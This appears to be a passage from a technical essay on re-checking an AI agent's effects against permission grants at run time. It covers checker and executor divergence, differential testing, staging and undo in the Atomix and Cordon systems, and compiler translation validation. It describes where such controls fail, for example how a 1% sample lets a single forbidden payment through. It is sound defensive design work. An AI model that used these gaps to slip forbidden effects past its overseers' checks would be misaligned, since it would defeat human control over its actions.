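A team can measure how often a new re-check refuses effects by first running it in a mode that reports refusals without enforcing them. Khlebnikov and Lakos see practical reasons to report the failure and continue when a new check fails in software that has long worked well. The re-check does not protect the system during this trial.

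Disagreement is more dangerous when it arises between a check and the code that acts on the result. On Android phones, the component that verified an app's signature read the app's ZIP file differently from the component that installed it. An attacker could therefore get a phone to install unverified contents, as Momot and colleagues explain. The fix included using the same parser, the code that interprets the file, for both jobs.

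That repair does not justify sharing code between the checker and the re-check. Both have to approve an effect, so the worst result of a disagreement between them is a refusal. But if the re-check interprets a request differently from the code that performs it, a forbidden effect can go through. The re-check should therefore share its interpretation with that code, as `perform` does, but not with the checker.

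### One specification, two programs

Separate programs can become inconsistent as engineers change them. Suppose the grant format gains a size limit for posts, and the checker supports it two months before the executor does. During those months, an executor that ignores unknown fields will not enforce the limit, while one that rejects unknown fields will refuse every grant that includes the limit.

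Engineers can keep the two checks from diverging by generating both from one specification, as ETAS does, but any mistake in the specification then affects both. Writing the checks separately reduces that risk but makes them more likely to diverge.

A sensible compromise is one grant format with two implementations. The team writes down exactly what each kind of entry means and gives the format a version number. The executor does not load a task if it does not support the grant's version. Different people write the code that interprets grants for the checker and for the executor. The team then runs both programs on the same cases and investigates every difference, a method called differential testing.

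The checker examines a whole task, while the re-check examines a single request, so the test needs cases that suit both. A generator can produce a random grant and a tiny task that causes one fixed effect. If the checker accepts the task but the re-check refuses the effect, either the checker has a hole or the re-check is too strict. If the checker refuses the task but the re-check would allow the effect, either the re-check has a hole or the checker is too strict.

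If the programs disagree on 1 in 10,000 generated cases, testing 30,000 cases has a 95% chance of revealing at least one disagreement. About 30 million cases without a disagreement are needed to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. This is feasible because each case is small, but the result applies only to cases like the generated ones. The generator should therefore produce plenty of links, unusual spellings and explicit port numbers. Differential testing cannot reveal a mistake that leads both programs to the same wrong answer.

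A simple grant format makes agreement easier to establish. Momot and colleagues recommend formats with deterministic context-free grammars, because an algorithm can decide whether two such grammars accept exactly the same inputs. No algorithm can do this for context-free grammars in general. A plain list of operations, targets and limits easily fits into the deterministic class. Two programs that accept the same grants may still disagree about what an entry means, as they did about the moved folder.

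### Stopping halfway

Suppose the invoice task also moves each invoice to a folder called `done` after reading it, and the grant allows this. If the executor then refuses the post because of the port number, all 200 invoices are already in `done`, the accounts department has received nothing, and tomorrow's run will find the original folder empty. A refusal before the first effect, like LACUNA's rejection of a whole snippet, leaves nothing to clean up.

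The executor can catch some of these disagreements early by using its own code to compare every entry in the certificate with the grant when it loads the task. It would then find the problem with the port number before moving any files. This does not help with values that are known only during the run.

For those cases, designers can hold effects back until the task finishes (staging) or reverse effects that have already happened (undo, or compensation). A transaction groups effects with the aim that all of them take hold or none do, and it can use both methods.

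Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a transaction system for agents that handles each effect according to whether anyone can delay or reverse it:

| Effect | During the task | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable, such as a change to data in memory | Holds it back | Applies it | Discards it |
| Reversible, such as a hotel reservation | Performs it | Keeps it | Cancels it |
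| Irreversible, such as an email | Holds it back | Sends it | Discards it |

The Atomix evaluation used 500 tasks that tried to send a message but then had to stop, for instance because a tool failed or timed out. With no transaction system, all 500 messages went out. Undo alone still let 400 out, because a sent email can't be taken back, and restarting from a saved checkpoint let out 200. Atomix let out none, and delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid tasks. Two older methods also let out none, but needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

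These results depend on classifying each effect correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the messages, 300 of the 500 went out. Staging also gives a task a placeholder instead of the real reply, so the task cannot use a payment's confirmation number in its next step. If a task has two irreversible effects, Atomix has to release one first, and that effect remains if the second fails permanently. Only the outside services could prevent this, by supporting a joint commit.

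*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages more of the work. It makes file changes in a shadow copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox, then validates everything together before committing any of it. This matters when a grant limits quantity. If the grant allows 20 deletions and a faulty task attempts 1,000, `perform` allows the first 20 and refuses the next, while Cordon can find the excess in the staged deletions and discard them all.

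Cordon blocked the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, while simpler defences blocked it in 14. The team designed these workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. The undo tests are more informative. In 15 trials, Cordon reversed a failed step in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Restoring files with Git, a common version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never continue. When a user approved every risky action in the 45 workflows, Cordon increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

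Staging also changes when the re-check should happen. A user may withdraw a grant while a post waits in the outbox, so the executor has to check the post against the grant at release.

Undoing an action requires reliable information about what happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes tools that time out after sending a request or complete only part of an update. It proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended result has appeared and retries without repeating the effect.

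### Complacency and extra code

Engineers who expect the re-check to catch their mistakes may test the checker less, and it would not take much of this to cancel the benefit. In the invented example with shared faults, the re-check cut harmful tasks to about a third. If less testing made the checker miss 3 bad tasks in 1,000 instead of 1, the system would be about as safe as a careful checker alone.

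Teams can guard against this by treating every failed re-check as an incident, since re-checks should never fail in a correct system. They can also test the checker with the re-check switched off, and reward people for finding bugs in either layer, as Aptos does.

The re-check also has its own bugs. Khlebnikov and Lakos warn that code for handling defects is especially likely to be faulty, because it almost never runs and is hard to test. In `perform`, the comparison runs for every effect, but the refusal code rarely runs. Engineers can test the refusal code by sending forbidden requests to a test executor. Khlebnikov and Lakos also doubt that a program with a known defect can reliably repair itself, which is a good reason for `perform` to stop the task instead of guessing what it was meant to do.

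Attackers can use any unnecessary power in a validator. Momot and colleagues give the example of Elasticsearch, a search engine that let users submit scripts in a general-purpose language and tried to filter out the dangerous ones. The filter missed some, so attackers could run any code. A re-check is safer if it only looks up requests in a list. A logical error in the re-check cannot make the checker accept a bad task, but a memory error could give an attacker control of the executor, which would make the system less secure than having no re-check.

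### Checking the compiler's output instead

A team worried mainly about compiler bugs could look for them before the run. Proving an entire compiler correct is a huge project. Translation validation, which proves after each compilation that the output matches its source program, is a smaller one.

Scott, Perez and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, a tool of this kind, and describe it in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2025). It works with Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones. A Copilot program processes streams of values and calls a function when a condition becomes true. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and calls `heaton` when the average falls below 18 degrees. The compiler translates this into C code that keeps the five values in an array.

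CopilotVerifier checks the translation in four steps:

1. It turns the Copilot program into logical formulas.
2. It compiles the C code with Clang, a standard C compiler, and turns the result into formulas too.
3. It proves that the stream and the array start with matching values.
4. It proves that if they match before a time step, both versions call the same functions with the same arguments during that step and still match afterwards.

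Steps 3 and 4 together establish that the two versions behave alike however long they run. An automated solver does the proofs, so users rarely have to add anything.

The tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory. In one case, the C code for the sign function returned 1 for zero, but the Copilot language specifies 0. The project took the team just under a year and 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 in an existing library.

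The guarantee still depends on Clang and on the two translations into formulas. The tool runs Clang without optimisation, so it does not cover errors that Clang introduces if users later compile the same code with optimisation. It also sometimes fails to verify a correct program. For example, it cannot prove on its own that an index alternating between 1 and 0 stays inside a two-item array. Agent-written tasks would probably be harder to verify, since most useful tasks contain loops and Copilot's C code contains no loops or recursion.

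Of the three faults that a re-check targets, translation validation covers only compiler bugs:

| Fault | Validating the compiler's output | Re-checking effects |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler bug adds a post to another host | Finds it before the run | Refuses the post |
| A compiler bug produces a wrong total | Finds it before the run | Misses it |
| Somebody alters the task after validation | Misses it | Refuses effects outside the grant |
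| A malicious input exploits a bug in the source program | Misses it, because the compiler preserved the bug | Refuses effects outside the grant |

A hash of the task's bytes would detect the alteration. The checker in the invoice example reads the compiled task, so it should already find the extra post. Translation validation would mainly help that system by protecting the total, which no comparison with a grant can do.

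The two methods can also work together. Copilot programs are run-time monitors, so Scott and colleagues have in effect shown how to verify the compiled code of a second layer. A team could verify its re-check in the same way.

### When to repeat, sample or omit the check

An executor could also save time by re-checking a random sample of effects. With a 1% sample, a single forbidden payment has a 99% chance of going through, so this offers little protection against an attacker who has to succeed only once. Sampling is much better at revealing faults that recur. If a compiler bug causes 500 forbidden effects over many runs, the sample has a 99.3% chance of including at least one.

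Designers should re-check every hard-to-reverse effect if the compiler or checker changes often, if outsiders can influence the effect's target, or if a task might reach the executor without certification. The re-check should use different code from the checker, and the team should have tested it for false denials.

Sampling makes sense when effects are frequent and easy to reverse, and comparing each one would noticeably slow the task. The same concern about speed led Aptos to exempt or defer some of Move's checks.

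Designers can omit the repeated check when it would run the same code on the same data as the checker. It would then add little except protection against later changes to the task, which the hash already covers. They should also omit it when the executor cannot enforce the rule without many false denials, as with information flow. But the executor always needs the signature, the hash and the open checks.

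For the invoice task, the executor should re-check the post every time, because nobody can retract the summary after it goes out. The executor doesn't need to test the text of each path separately, since it has to check the opened file's real location anyway. Counting the reads takes almost no time, so skipping it would save little. Sampling would suit a task that makes millions of small reads from a local cache, where comparing a read with the grant could take as long as the read itself.
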